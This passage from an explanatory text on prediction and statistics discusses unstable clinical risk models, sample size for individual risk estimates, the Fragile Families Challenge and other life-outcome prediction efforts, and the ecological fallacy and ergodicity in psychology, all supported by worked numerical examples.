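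The unstable model already had a lasso penalty. To see how much the penalty helps, Riley and Collins took 752 GUSTO-I patients, 53 of whom died, and added 20 columns of random numbers to seven real predictors. Without a penalty, the refitted models' predictions for patients with an original risk of 0.3 had a 95 per cent range of about 0.05 to 0.7. The lasso narrowed this range only to about 0.1 to 0.6. It selected different predictors in different resamples, sometimes keeping random numbers and dropping real predictors.

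The strength of a penalty is estimated from the same small sample as the model's coefficients. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, studied a method that multiplies every coefficient by the same shrinkage factor. For a model of blood pressure fitted to 262 patients, the best estimate of this factor was 0.94, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With 50 patients, the estimate was 0.78 and the interval ran from 0.43 to 1.21, a range that includes both cutting the coefficients by more than half and enlarging them by a fifth. Penalties improve predictions on average, but their strength is hardest to estimate in small samples, where they are most needed.

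More flexible methods can be even less stable. Using the 752 patients and only the seven real predictors, Riley and Collins found an average change in predicted risk of 0.019 for the lasso and 0.047 for a random forest with the software's default settings. Limiting the depth of the trees reduced the forest's average change to 0.019 as well. But when they set aside 300 patients to correct the forest's predicted risks, the figure rose to 0.045, mainly because fewer patients were left to fit the forest.

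Neural networks add another source of instability, because their training starts from random weights. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) compared them with logistic regression on simulated data and on GUSTO-I. Overall performance was similar, but the networks' individual predictions varied more. In the simulation with 500 training cases, the 95 per cent range of predictions for people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5 was about 26 percentage points wide with standard logistic regression and 49 points with a two-layer network.

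When Miller and Blume kept the training data fixed and changed only the random numbers used in training, the neural network's range was still 14 points wide. Standard logistic regression gave the same answer every time. Miller and Blume say that changing the random numbers and changing the training data cause comparable instability in neural networks, but in this test new data had more than three times the effect.

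In the GUSTO-I data, the networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients. These patients were often so far above the treatment threshold of about 7 per cent that the variation would not have changed the decision.

### Who should take a statin?

An unstable model can still do good if it improves decisions across a population. In England, guidelines recommend considering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 10 per cent. Riley and colleagues suggest that this policy may reduce disease in the population even if the risk estimates for individuals are unstable.

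Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, provide numbers for this argument. They had records of nearly 1.9 million women to build models from, so they could draw fresh samples instead of relying on the bootstrap. They fitted one model to all these records and used it to calculate a reference risk for each woman in a separate group. They then fitted 1,000 models at each of several sample sizes and compared the models' predictions for the women in that group.

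| Women in each sample | Typical range of predictions for a woman at 9–10% | Women at 14–15% put below the 10% threshold | Median c-statistic | Median net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,434 | 14.4 points | 26.9% | 0.857 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 points | 2.5% | 0.867 | 0.021 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 points | under 0.01% | 0.868 | 0.022 |

The ranges leave out the highest and lowest 5 per cent of predictions. The smallest sample size, 1,434, comes from a published formula for the minimum needed to fit such a model.

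Net benefit measures how useful a model is for deciding whom to treat. At a 10 per cent threshold, it is

share of people rightly treated − (1/9) × share of people treated unnecessarily

The fraction is 1/9 because, if everyone at exactly 10 per cent risk is treated, nine people are treated unnecessarily for each one who would otherwise become ill. A net benefit of 0.022 is worth as much as rightly treating 22 people in every 1,000 and treating nobody unnecessarily. A typical model from the smallest samples achieved the equivalent of 20 per 1,000, although using it would have left more than a quarter of the women at 14 to 15 per cent risk without a statin. The overall loss is small partly because the threshold is the risk at which the benefits and drawbacks of treatment balance. A wrong decision about someone close to it therefore does little harm on average, while most people far above it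 get treatment whichever model the doctor uses.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, argue that benefit to the population is sufficient reason to use a model, even if an equally useful model would give the same patient the opposite advice. That is a good argument for a health service choosing a policy, but it is less helpful to a woman deciding whether to take a drug for years. Riley and colleagues point out that most consultations aim to improve the individual's outcome. Pate and colleagues add that instability is a problem for populations too, since the less stable models had a lower net benefit. The population benefit argument therefore supports using an imperfect model, but not presenting its output to a patient as a precise measurement. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision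 making* notes that English guidance calls such scores approximate for a specific patient.

### How many patients are enough?

The usual minimum sample sizes aim for a good estimate of the average risk and little overfitting. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, calculate how many patients a study needs for precise individual risks. For logistic regression without a penalty, the 95 per cent interval around a patient's risk p is, on the scale of log-odds,

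ln(p / (1 − p)) ± 1.96 × √(v / n)

where n is the number of patients in the study and v depends on the patient's characteristics and the spread of the predictors. Rare combinations of characteristics usually have a larger v. Halving the width of the interval on this scale takes four times as many patients.

One example model predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three warning signs: loss of feeling, a missing pulse in the foot, and a previous ulcer or amputation. The usual minimum sample size for this model is 453 patients. About 2 per cent of patients have all three signs. Their predicted risk is 0.49, with a v of about 95, and a sample of 453 gives an interval from 0.28 to 0.70. Narrowing every patient's interval to a width of 0.1 or less would take 9,126 patients.

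That much precision may be unnecessary. Doctors might offer preventive treatment at a risk of 6 per cent, and the whole interval from 28 to 70 per cent is far above that. If the treatment were costly enough to justify a threshold of 20 per cent, patients with a risk of 13 per cent would become the main concern, and about 1,224 patients would be a reasonable sample size. Patients very close to a threshold will still be hard to classify unless the study is enormous.

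Predictions can also be much less precise for small groups within a study. Riley and colleagues examined a model of kidney injury in intensive care that included ethnicity as a predictor. With 795 patients, the interval around each prediction was on average 0.13 wide for white patients and 0.35 wide for Asian patients, who made up about 2 per cent of the total.

These calculations assume that the researchers have chosen the right kind of model and the right population. Barreñada and colleagues tested what happens when those choices vary too. They predicted whether ovarian tumours were cancerous using 33 modelling methods, six ways of defining or handling the data, and patients from three hospitals. They fitted each of the 594 combinations to 100 different samples and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 patients.

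| Patients in each sample | Average 95% range, new samples only | Average 95% range, all choices varied |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

Larger samples nearly eliminated the disagreement due to sampling but hardly reduced disagreement from other sources. With 10,000 patients per sample, an average of 11 per cent of the models still disagreed with the majority about whether to recommend surgery for a given patient. The average c-statistic was 0.92 or 0.93 throughout. The large samples were synthetic, generated from real patients' records, but the disagreement was already large with samples of 400.

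### What a risk of 0.2 means

A heart attack patient either dies within 30 days or survives, so neither outcome can prove a predicted risk of 0.2 right or wrong. The prediction means that among 100 patients with the same eight recorded characteristics, about 20 would die. Riley and colleagues suggest that doctors explain risks to patients this way.

A patient's group depends on what the researchers recorded. Suppose a new blood test divides those 100 patients into 25 who test positive, of whom 16 die, and 75 who test negative, of whom 4 die. A patient who tests positive now has a risk of 0.64 instead of 0.2. Both figures are correct because they describe different groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Barreñada and colleagues conclude from it that no truly individual risk exists.

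The range from 0 to 0.8 in the small heart attack study reflected uncertainty about the group's death rate. The full data narrowed that range to between 0.15 and 0.25, but it was still uncertain which members of the group would die. Even with 40,830 patients, the model explained only about 21 per cent of the variation in who died.

Doctors disagree about how much of this to tell patients. A relative of someone with a rare bone cancer told Riley and colleagues that the family had heard of a "70% chance of survival" and later wondered how reliable that figure was. The relative thought that knowing its uncertainty might have changed the treatment. But many people already find a single risk hard to interpret, and a range around it may make them more anxious. Riley and colleagues recommend that developers always report the uncertainty of a model's predictions, but that doctors decide with each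 patient how much to discuss.

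## Children's lives that 160 teams could not predict

The heart attack model used eight facts about each patient and explained about 21 per cent of the variation in who died. In 2017 a group of social scientists gave other researchers almost 13,000 facts about each of several thousand American families and asked them to predict six outcomes for each family. The best predictions explained 23 per cent of the variation in one outcome, 19 per cent in another and very little in the other four.

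*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes this competition, the Fragile Families Challenge. The data came from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They interviewed parents and teachers, and later the children. On home visits they gave psychological tests, measured height and weight, and took notes on the home and neighbourhood. Social scientists had already published more than 750 articles using these data.

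### Six outcomes that nobody had seen

No outside researcher had seen the age-15 data when the organisers designed the competition. They chose six outcomes from these data: the child's grade point average (GPA), the child's "grit" (a measure of perseverance), material hardship in the household, eviction, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

Entrants received 12,942 variables, recorded from birth to age 9, for 4,242 families. They also received the six outcomes for half of the families, to train their models on. The organisers split the other half into a validation set, on which entrants could check their scores during the competition, and a test set. Even the organisers did not know how well any entry predicted the test set until the competition was over. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

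The organisers scored each entry on the test set by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when predicting the training average for everyone)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1. Predicting the average for everyone scores 0, and anything worse than that gets a negative score.

The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for GPA, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for each of the other four outcomes. For GPA, the best team's typical error was only 10 per cent smaller than if it had predicted the average for every child, since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.90. With an R² of 0.05, the reduction is 2.5 per cent.

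For a yes-or-no outcome, if a model's predicted risks are accurate on average, its R² equals the gap between the average risk it gives to people who experience the event and the average it gives to everyone else. About 6 per cent of the training families had faced eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*. A model with an R² of 0.05 would therefore give an average risk of about 11 per cent to families that later faced eviction and 6 per cent to the rest.

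Salganik and colleagues compared the entries with a simple regression that used four predictors chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best entries did only slightly better than this benchmark, and many did worse. Even that small lead is slightly overstated, because the organisers picked the winners and measured their accuracy on the same families.

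### The same families defeated every team

The teams used quite different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Every team predicted many of the children well and a few badly. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. The hardest cases were those far from the average, such as children with very low or very high grades and families that had been through an eviction.

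Severe overfitting would usually look different. Flexible models that fit accidents tend to fit different ones, so their predictions scatter, as the heart attack models' predictions did. Averaging them then helps, because

average squared error of the models = squared error of their average prediction + spread of the models around that average

Suppose a child's GPA is 1.75 and two models predict 2.0 and 4.0. Their average squared error is 2.56, while their average prediction, 3.0, has a squared error of 1.56. If the models predict 2.9 and 3.1 instead, averaging reduces the squared error only from 1.57 to 1.56. The Challenge entries were more like the second pair, and combining them did not substantially improve the predictions.

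This evidence has a weakness, since all the teams trained on the same families and could have learned some of the same chance patterns. But overfitting cannot be why the benchmark predicted so badly. A regression with four predictors has perhaps ten coefficients once the categories are coded, and with about 2,000 training families, fitting noise should raise its expected squared error by only about half of one per cent. Some of the complex entries that did worse than the benchmark probably overfitted, but even the best entries did not beat it by much.

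The agreement between teams does not show that better predictions were impossible. A model with little useful information is most accurate overall when its predictions stay close to the average, but it then makes large errors on children who are far from average. This would happen whether the data lacked the necessary information or contained it but every team failed to extract it.

### Interviews with 40 families

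Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, express these two possibilities as an equation:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variance of the outcome among children who have identical values on every recorded variable, averaged over all such groups. Learning error is the average squared gap between a model's prediction and the group's true mean outcome. It combines the squared bias and the variance from the three-part equation used earlier for the London temperatures.

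For example, suppose three identical-looking children have GPAs of 2, 3 and 4. The best prediction for each is 3, which leaves an irreducible error of 0.67. A model that predicts 2.5 adds a learning error of 0.25, for a total of 0.92. A better method or more training data could remove the 0.25, but the 0.67 would remain until somebody recorded a new fact that distinguished the children, which would change the prediction task.

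To find out what such facts might be, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best Challenge model had predicted. The main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

Some of the surprises came from events after age 9. A boy the researchers call Charles attended school online and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the term covered by the survey, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The model had predicted a GPA of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered. A girl called Bella had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out.

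In other cases, the survey had missed something earlier in the child's life. An elderly neighbour got a girl called Lola ready for school while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and her grandparents provided an address that got her into a better school. Lola's GPA was 3.75, compared with a prediction of 3.04. Hennessey had said in the survey at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four answers. In the interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her GPA was 1.25, while the model had predicted 2.71.

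These explanations are plausible, but interviews cannot test them. People can usually find a reason for bad grades afterwards, and other children lose a parent or play video games in the basement without failing at school. The interviews are better evidence on whether asking a few more questions would have helped. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list that would have greatly improved the predictions, and the things that seemed to matter were different in almost every family.

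Learning error is also likely to be large. Even if an expert could cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000, a linear model that included them and all their pairwise interactions would have 500,500 coefficients to estimate from 2,121 families. Nobody knows which kind of error is larger. Salganik told the science writer Anil Ananthaswamy, in *The Book of Life*, that researchers cannot measure the two separately in these data.

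### Was the sample too small?

The teams might have predicted better with more than 2,121 training families, or with a survey that recorded different things or preserved the order of events. More families would reduce only learning error, while more variables would reduce irreducible error but might increase learning error.

National registers have let researchers test this with millions of people. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) turned Danish records into a sequence of events for each person and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on these sequences. The model predicted early death about 11 per cent better than existing methods. That is a real improvement, though death is a very different outcome from school grades.

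A closer parallel is a Dutch competition described by Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. Using data up to 2020, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams trained their models on official records of about 4 million people. Others used a survey that had only 987 training cases with known outcomes.

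| | Best register model | Best survey model |
|---|---|---|
| People who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Share of them the model identified | 64% | 66% |
| Share of its predicted births that happened | 55% | 91% |
| F1 score | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The F1 score combines the second and third rows into one number, with a maximum of 1. It tends to be higher when the outcome is more common, which favours the survey. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller squared error.

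With a training sample as small as the survey's, the best register model's F1 score fell from 0.59 to 0.50, but beyond about 100,000 people, more data brought hardly any improvement. A transformer and a fine-tuned language model each scored 0.57, slightly below the winning method, which combined many decision trees. The top five register models all missed the same 21 per cent of the people who had a child.

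The part of the objection about the kind of data holds up better. The survey had asked people whether and when they intended to have children, and a model that used only their answers scored 0.64. Even large numbers of tax and housing records did not make up for leaving that question out. It is less clear what question would be as useful for predicting school grades, since children do not plan at nine to do badly at school at fifteen.

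Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well anyone could predict births if the only uncertainty came from conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. They simulated people whose age, relationship and intentions were fully known, and found a maximum F1 score between 0.88 and 0.96 for the register data. Biological chance therefore explains only part of the shortfall. The simulation left out chance in other parts of life, such as a break-up or a lost job, so the true maximum is probably lower.

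Language models may still improve on this. In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026) wrote text summaries of 6 million Dutch lives and fine-tuned a language model on them to predict births. It beat a simple demographic model, and it improved when the summaries included the predictions of a tree-based model. Ananthaswamy reports that it did not beat the best conventional method. The language model had only 8 billion parameters because the data could not leave a secure computing facility, so the result is weak evidence of what the largest models could do.

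Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *LifeSentence*. They fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. Given a history cut off at a random point, the model correctly predicted the type of the next event 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for the best conventional method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.0 per cent.

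The gain in timing is large, but this is an easier question than the one the Challenge asked. Some events follow almost automatically from the one before, as the end of military service follows its start. A model can do well on such sequences without being able to predict what will happen to a particular child six years later.

### Another 479 outcomes

The six outcomes in the Challenge may have happened to be unusually difficult to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 for the same families, including five of the original six. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and used nested cross-validation to choose and test the best one.

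The median R² was 0.03. The chosen model did no better than predicting the average for 31 per cent of the outcomes, and its median advantage over a single-predictor regression was 0.01. The results for the five original outcomes were similar to those of the Challenge winners.

A few outcomes were much easier to predict with the same families and methods. R² was 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. For height, a model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 also reached 0.62. For income, a single predictor did as well as the full procedure. A small sample can therefore still give good predictions when an earlier measurement contains most of the information needed to predict the outcome.

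Cantrell and colleagues caution against applying these figures directly to the models that social services use. Those models often predict only weeks or months ahead, which should be easier. But they also have to work in later years, when old patterns may no longer hold, whereas the researchers tested their models on children from the same cohort.

### Planning for 2,000 families and deciding about one

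Group averages can be useful even when individual outcomes are hard to predict. Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate a group's mean well even when its members differ widely. Suppose a city has 2,000 families whose average risk of eviction is 11 per cent. If that rate is right and the evictions are independent of one another, the city should expect about 220 evictions, and the number will almost certainly fall between 180 and 260. That range is narrow enough to set the budget for an emergency rent fund or decide how many advisers to hire. A sudden rise in rents would affect many families at once and make the forecast much less reliable.

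The same 11 per cent is of little use for judging any one family. If the city treated all 2,000 as heading for eviction, it would be wrong about 1,780 of them. That may not matter if the city only sends them a letter offering advice, but it matters a great deal if the prediction influences whether a child stays with their parents. A risk score also doesn't show whether the city's help would work, and Lundberg and colleagues advise decision-makers to pay more attention to that than to accuracy.

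Salganik and colleagues recommend that before adopting a complex model, policymakers check whether it is accurate enough for the decision at hand and whether it beats a simple model or an expert. Someone who knows the child may also have information that no dataset contains. For example, Charles's mother found out about the basement and sent him back upstairs, whereas the best model in the Challenge predicted that he would get good grades.

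## Correlations that hold across people but not within them

Suppose a typing school tests three typists at two speeds each and counts their errors.

| Typist | Slower test | Faster test |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20 words a minute, 10 errors | 30 words a minute, 12 errors |
| Ben | 50 words a minute, 6 errors | 60 words a minute, 8 errors |
| Cleo | 80 words a minute, 2 errors | 90 words a minute, 4 errors |

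Faster typists make fewer errors. Over the six tests, the correlation between speed and errors is −0.88, and the best straight line is

errors = 13.6 − 0.12 × speed

The line describes the differences between typists well, since practice makes people both faster and more accurate, but it does not show what happens when one typist speeds up. It predicts that Ben would make 1.2 fewer errors if he typed ten words a minute faster, when he would actually make two more, as would Ada and Cleo. The models of children's lives also relied on comparisons between families, so even an accurate one would not have shown what a change would do for a particular child.

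Reading the line as advice to Ben is an example of the ecological fallacy, drawing a conclusion about individuals from a result about a group. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Ecological fallacy*, give a simpler example: if 20 per cent of adults smoke, it does not follow that each adult smokes 20 per cent of the time. Unlike this mistake in reasoning, Simpson's paradox is a pattern in data. It occurs when a trend within subgroups disappears or reverses once the subgroups are combined. Here, each typist's two tests form a subgroup.

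Ergodicity is the condition under which results across people also describe one person over time. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) explain in *Ergodicity in psychology* that the process must be stationary, meaning its averages, variances and correlations do not change over time, and homogeneous, meaning they are the same for everyone. The typists' process is not homogeneous because their averages differ, even though they all respond to speed in the same way. People can also differ in how they respond. Hamaker and Schuurman describe some schoolchildren who usually worked harder after feeling in control of a task, and others who relaxed.

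### Literacy and birthplace in 1930

The classic demonstration compares places instead of repeated tests. Robinson analysed US census figures for 97 million people aged ten and over in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Among those born abroad, 9.9 per cent were illiterate, compared with 3.1 per cent of those born in the US, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy across individuals was positive, at 0.118. But the correlation between the percentage born abroad and the percentage illiterate was −0.526 across the states and −0.619 across the nine census divisions.

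Two invented states show how this can happen. In the first, immigrants make up 20 per cent of residents, and 8 per cent of immigrants and 1 per cent of natives are illiterate, so the overall illiteracy rate is 2.4 per cent. In the second, immigrants make up only 2 per cent of residents, and 12 per cent of immigrants and 7 per cent of natives are illiterate, so the overall rate is 7.1 per cent. Immigrants are less literate than natives in both states, but they make up a larger share of the population in the state with less illiteracy.

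State totals for foreign birth and illiteracy don't show how many people are both foreign-born and illiterate. If a town of 1,000 people has 100 foreign-born residents and 50 illiterate ones, the number who are both could be anything from 0 to 50. Even when a correlation has the same sign in grouped data as it does across individuals, its size may be badly misleading. For race and illiteracy, Robinson found a correlation of 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across census divisions.

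Robinson also gave an equation that connects these correlations. Rearranged and applied to typists instead of states, it is

overall correlation = √(a × b) × correlation between the typists' averages + √((1 − a) × (1 − b)) × correlation within typists

where a is the share of the variation in speed that lies between typists, and b is the same share for errors. In the example a is 0.96 and b is 0.91. The averages have a correlation of −1 and the tests within typists have one of +1, so the overall figure is −0.94 + 0.06 = −0.88. The pattern within typists is perfect but barely affects the total, because the typists differ from one another much more than each of them varies.

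### Moods measured dozens of times

To test whether psychological correlations across people also hold within individuals, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, reanalysed six American and Dutch datasets, each with repeated measurements of between 63 and 535 people. Each dataset can be pictured as a grid with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. Two measurements can be correlated down one column, which gives a result for one person over time, or along one row, which gives the usual result across people at a single moment.

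Fisher and colleagues analyzed the same ratings both across people and within each person. This avoids a difficulty that Hamaker and Hoekstra mention, which is that studies across people often ask about the past month while diary studies ask about the past day.

| Pair of measurements | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person | Spread across occasions | Spread across persons |
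|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Low mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.39 | −0.35 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Good and bad mood, personality disorders | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Good and bad mood, drug trial | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
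| Good and bad mood, mindfulness trial | −0.50 | −0.58 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Calm good and bad mood, Dutch volunteers | −0.66 | −0.46 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Excited good and bad mood, Dutch volunteers | −0.43 | −0.39 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The spreads are standard deviations. The spread across occasions shows how much the group correlation changed from one row of the grid to another, and the spread across persons shows how much the correlations differed between columns. The spread across persons was two to four times as large as the spread across occasions. Fisher and colleagues judged that the average correlations agreed in four of the nine comparisons, all four between good and bad mood.

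The first three rows come from 43 people with anxiety or depression and 35 healthy people, who rated their feelings four times a day for about a month. People who felt more afraid also avoided more activities, but the link within a person was on average only half as strong. Some people showed no link, and Lundh (2023) points out in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* that a few avoided less when they were more afraid. This matters for exposure therapy, which has patients repeatedly face what they fear and assumes that less avoidance will lead to less fear. Fisher and colleagues want researchers to test whether people without the link respond differently to treatment. The correlations alone can't show whether they do, partly because a healthy person may show no link simply because they are hardly ever afraid.

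Low mood and worry go together so reliably across people that some psychologists have argued for putting depression and generalised anxiety disorder in the same class. In one sample of patients and healthy people, the correlation was 0.71 across the group but ranged from −0.11 to 0.89 within individuals. Mixing patients with healthy people probably explains part of the high group figure. Patients tend to score high on both feelings and healthy people low on both, which produces a correlation across the sample even if the two feelings do not rise and fall together in anyone.

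### Why held-out people confirm the error

An analyst who cross-validated the typing data, leaving out one typist at a time, would find nothing wrong. The line's mean squared error is 3.9, compared with 25 when using the average of the other two typists as the prediction, so the line is clearly the better model for a new typist's errors.

Suppose a fourth typist, Dev, joins the school. He usually types 40 words a minute with 9 errors, close to the 8.8 the line predicts. If he speeds up to 50, the line predicts 7.6 errors, but he makes 11. This failure is not overfitting, because the correlation between people is real and holds for new people from the same population. It is not irreducible error either, because testing each typist a second time is enough to reveal it.

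An analyst can catch the mistake with held-out data by predicting changes instead of levels. When Dev speeds up, the line predicts a change of −1.2 errors, but the true change is +2, so the prediction misses by 3.2. A forecast of no change would miss by only 2. This test requires at least two measurements of the same person, which a one-time survey does not provide.

### Measuring each person repeatedly

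Repeated measurements let an analyst compute a separate correlation for each person, as Fisher and colleagues did. They recommend that researchers who survey many people once also measure some of them repeatedly, to check whether the group result holds within individuals.

Ratings taken a few hours apart tend to be similar, which can distort a correlation over time. Fisher and colleagues therefore predicted each rating from earlier ones and correlated the parts left unexplained. The average within-person correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.33 for low mood and worry, and from 0.23 to 0.19 for fear and avoidance. The differences between people remained almost as large.

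A multilevel model analyses everyone together while letting individuals differ. For the typists it could take the form

errors = own average errors + own slope × (speed − own average speed)

Subtracting each typist's average speed separates the effect of speeding up from the differences between typists. A slope fitted to raw speeds can mix the two. In this example the slope is 0.2 for all three typists, or two extra errors for each additional ten words a minute.

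Real slopes differ from person to person, and a short series of measurements estimates them poorly. Multilevel models therefore pull each person's estimate towards the group's:

estimate = w × own slope + (1 − w) × average slope

w = V / (V + E)

A person's slope can be estimated by giving their own data a weight of w = V/(V + E) and the average slope the remaining weight, where V is the variance of the true slopes among people and E is the sampling variance of the person's own estimate. Suppose the average slope linking worry to low mood is 0.40, on a scale where a slope equals a correlation, and the true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2. One woman's own data give a slope of −0.10. If she gave 100 independent ratings, w is about 0.8 and the weighted estimate of her slope is 0.00. With 25 ratings, w is about 0.5 and the estimate is 0.15.

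Like a ridge penalty, a multilevel model makes estimates steadier but pulls unusual people towards an average that may not suit them. Fisher and colleagues analysed each person separately because they consider a multilevel estimate a deviation from the group result, not a true description of one person. The choice matters most when people fall into two distinct groups, one with positive slopes and one with negative slopes, because the average slope may then describe nobody.

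Repeated observation still does not establish a cause. A bad night's sleep could make someone both anxious and inactive the next day. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* (Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues, 2020) describes trials on a single patient that alternate a treatment and a placebo several times in random order. Such a trial gives much stronger evidence than a correlation about whether the treatment works for that patient.

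### How much did Fisher's comparison show?

The difference in spread is the least convincing part of the study. Each group correlation combines the answers of dozens of people, mostly the same ones each time, so it changes little from one occasion to the next. The spread of these group correlations does not estimate how much individuals differ. Fisher and colleagues calculate that a range expected to cover 99.7 per cent of correlations, judging by the group data, covers only 68 per cent of individuals. This follows from the spread among individuals being about three times as large, and it should worry only readers who had mistaken the precision of a group result for similarity among its members.

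The same problem affects their figures for single measurements. On a scale from 0 to 100, they report a spread in low mood of 22.0 points for individuals and 2.8 for the group. The group figure shows how far the average of all 78 people moved between occasions. It is too small to describe differences between people at one moment, since the sample mixed depressed and healthy people. Averaging 78 independent scores reduces their spread by a factor of √78, or about nine, which is close to the reported ratio of eight. In the blog post *Psychology, Neuroscience*, Neuroskeptic calls the study's examples convincing but its argument familiar, and repeats the average ratio of nearly eight without this qualification.

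Some of the spread across people must also be due to chance. *Heterogeneity in Individual Network Analysis* warns that sampling error and low statistical power can create apparent differences between individuals. Each person in the first sample gave about 130 ratings. If these were independent, the standard error of a correlation of 0.40 would be 0.07, a third of the observed spread of 0.22. Chance could explain all of the spread only if the 130 ratings contained no more information than about 16 independent ones. So the individual differences are probably real, but the most extreme cases are less certain. The lowest of the 78 estimates, −0.11, is within sampling error of zero and is likely to be too low, just as the best of 27 model scores is likely to be too high.

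In a 2019 letter, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried raise a more basic objection. Fisher and colleagues had written that group results apply to individuals only if a process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried reply that group results can still apply once researchers account for how people differ. For example, the typists' process is not ergodic, but after subtracting each typist's averages, the slope of 0.2 found for Ada and Ben also applies to Cleo.

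Adolf and Fried add that randomised trials can achieve something similar by design. Random assignment keeps stable differences between patients from biasing the comparison, so the result estimates the average effect within a person. This is a good defence of trials, but the average may not be true of any single patient, as with the blood-pressure drug.

They are also concerned about change over time. If Ada practised for years and passed through all six results in the table, her own correlation would be −0.88, the same as the group's, yet on any given day typing faster would still make her less accurate. So measuring one person repeatedly is not enough unless the measurements also match the period the question is about.

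### Questions that need a group

Many questions are about populations. Lundh argues that no study of single persons could replace surveys that measure how common a disorder is or look for its risk factors. Zuidersma and colleagues give the example of a farmer who wants to increase the yield of a whole lettuce field and does not care about any one plant. They also point out that one person's results cannot support a general claim, so studies of individuals need many participants too.

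McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) discuss a crowd whose average guess of an ox's weight was correct, at 1,197 pounds, although only one person had guessed that figure. A buyer could have relied on the average, but a psychologist who concluded from it that people judge weight perfectly would have been right about only one member of the crowd.

Robinson's warning can also lead researchers to neglect group-level effects. According to Harvard Medical School, a team that re-examined his study accepted his calculations but thought researchers had since put too much emphasis on individual data. For example, a state's school laws may affect everyone who lives there, and comparing residents of the same state cannot reveal that effect.

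### Brain scans of individual children

Newer studies have looked for the same problem in the brain. In *Functional connectivity heterogeneity and consequences for clinical and cognitive prediction*, Mattoni, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared a group-average map of connections between brain regions with the maps of individual adolescents. Mattoni says in Flux Society's *2026 Dissertation Award Winner Spotlight* (2026) that the average represented none of the more than 2,000 adolescents well. The 2025 paper contrasts this detailed map with a coarser one of connections within and between whole networks, so how well an average fits individuals may depend on its level of detail.

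*Beyond Structure and Change*, a 2026 study of intellectual development, treats ergodicity as a matter of degree. It scores from 0 to 100 how closely each person's development matches the pattern across their age group. The scores averaged 52 and ranged from 27 to 84, with no sharp division between people who fit and people who don't. The researchers had data from only two rounds of testing and used a model to extend them to ten.

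The strongest new evidence comes from *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of brain scans of 4,423 children aged nine or ten. The children had to press a button in response to a signal but hold back if a stop signal followed, as it did in 60 of each child's 360 trials. Children who were slower on average to press the button had more activity in the default mode network, which is involved in daydreaming (Digitale, 2026, *Group averages obscure how an individual's brain controls behavior*). But when a particular child was slower than usual, activity in that child's network fell.

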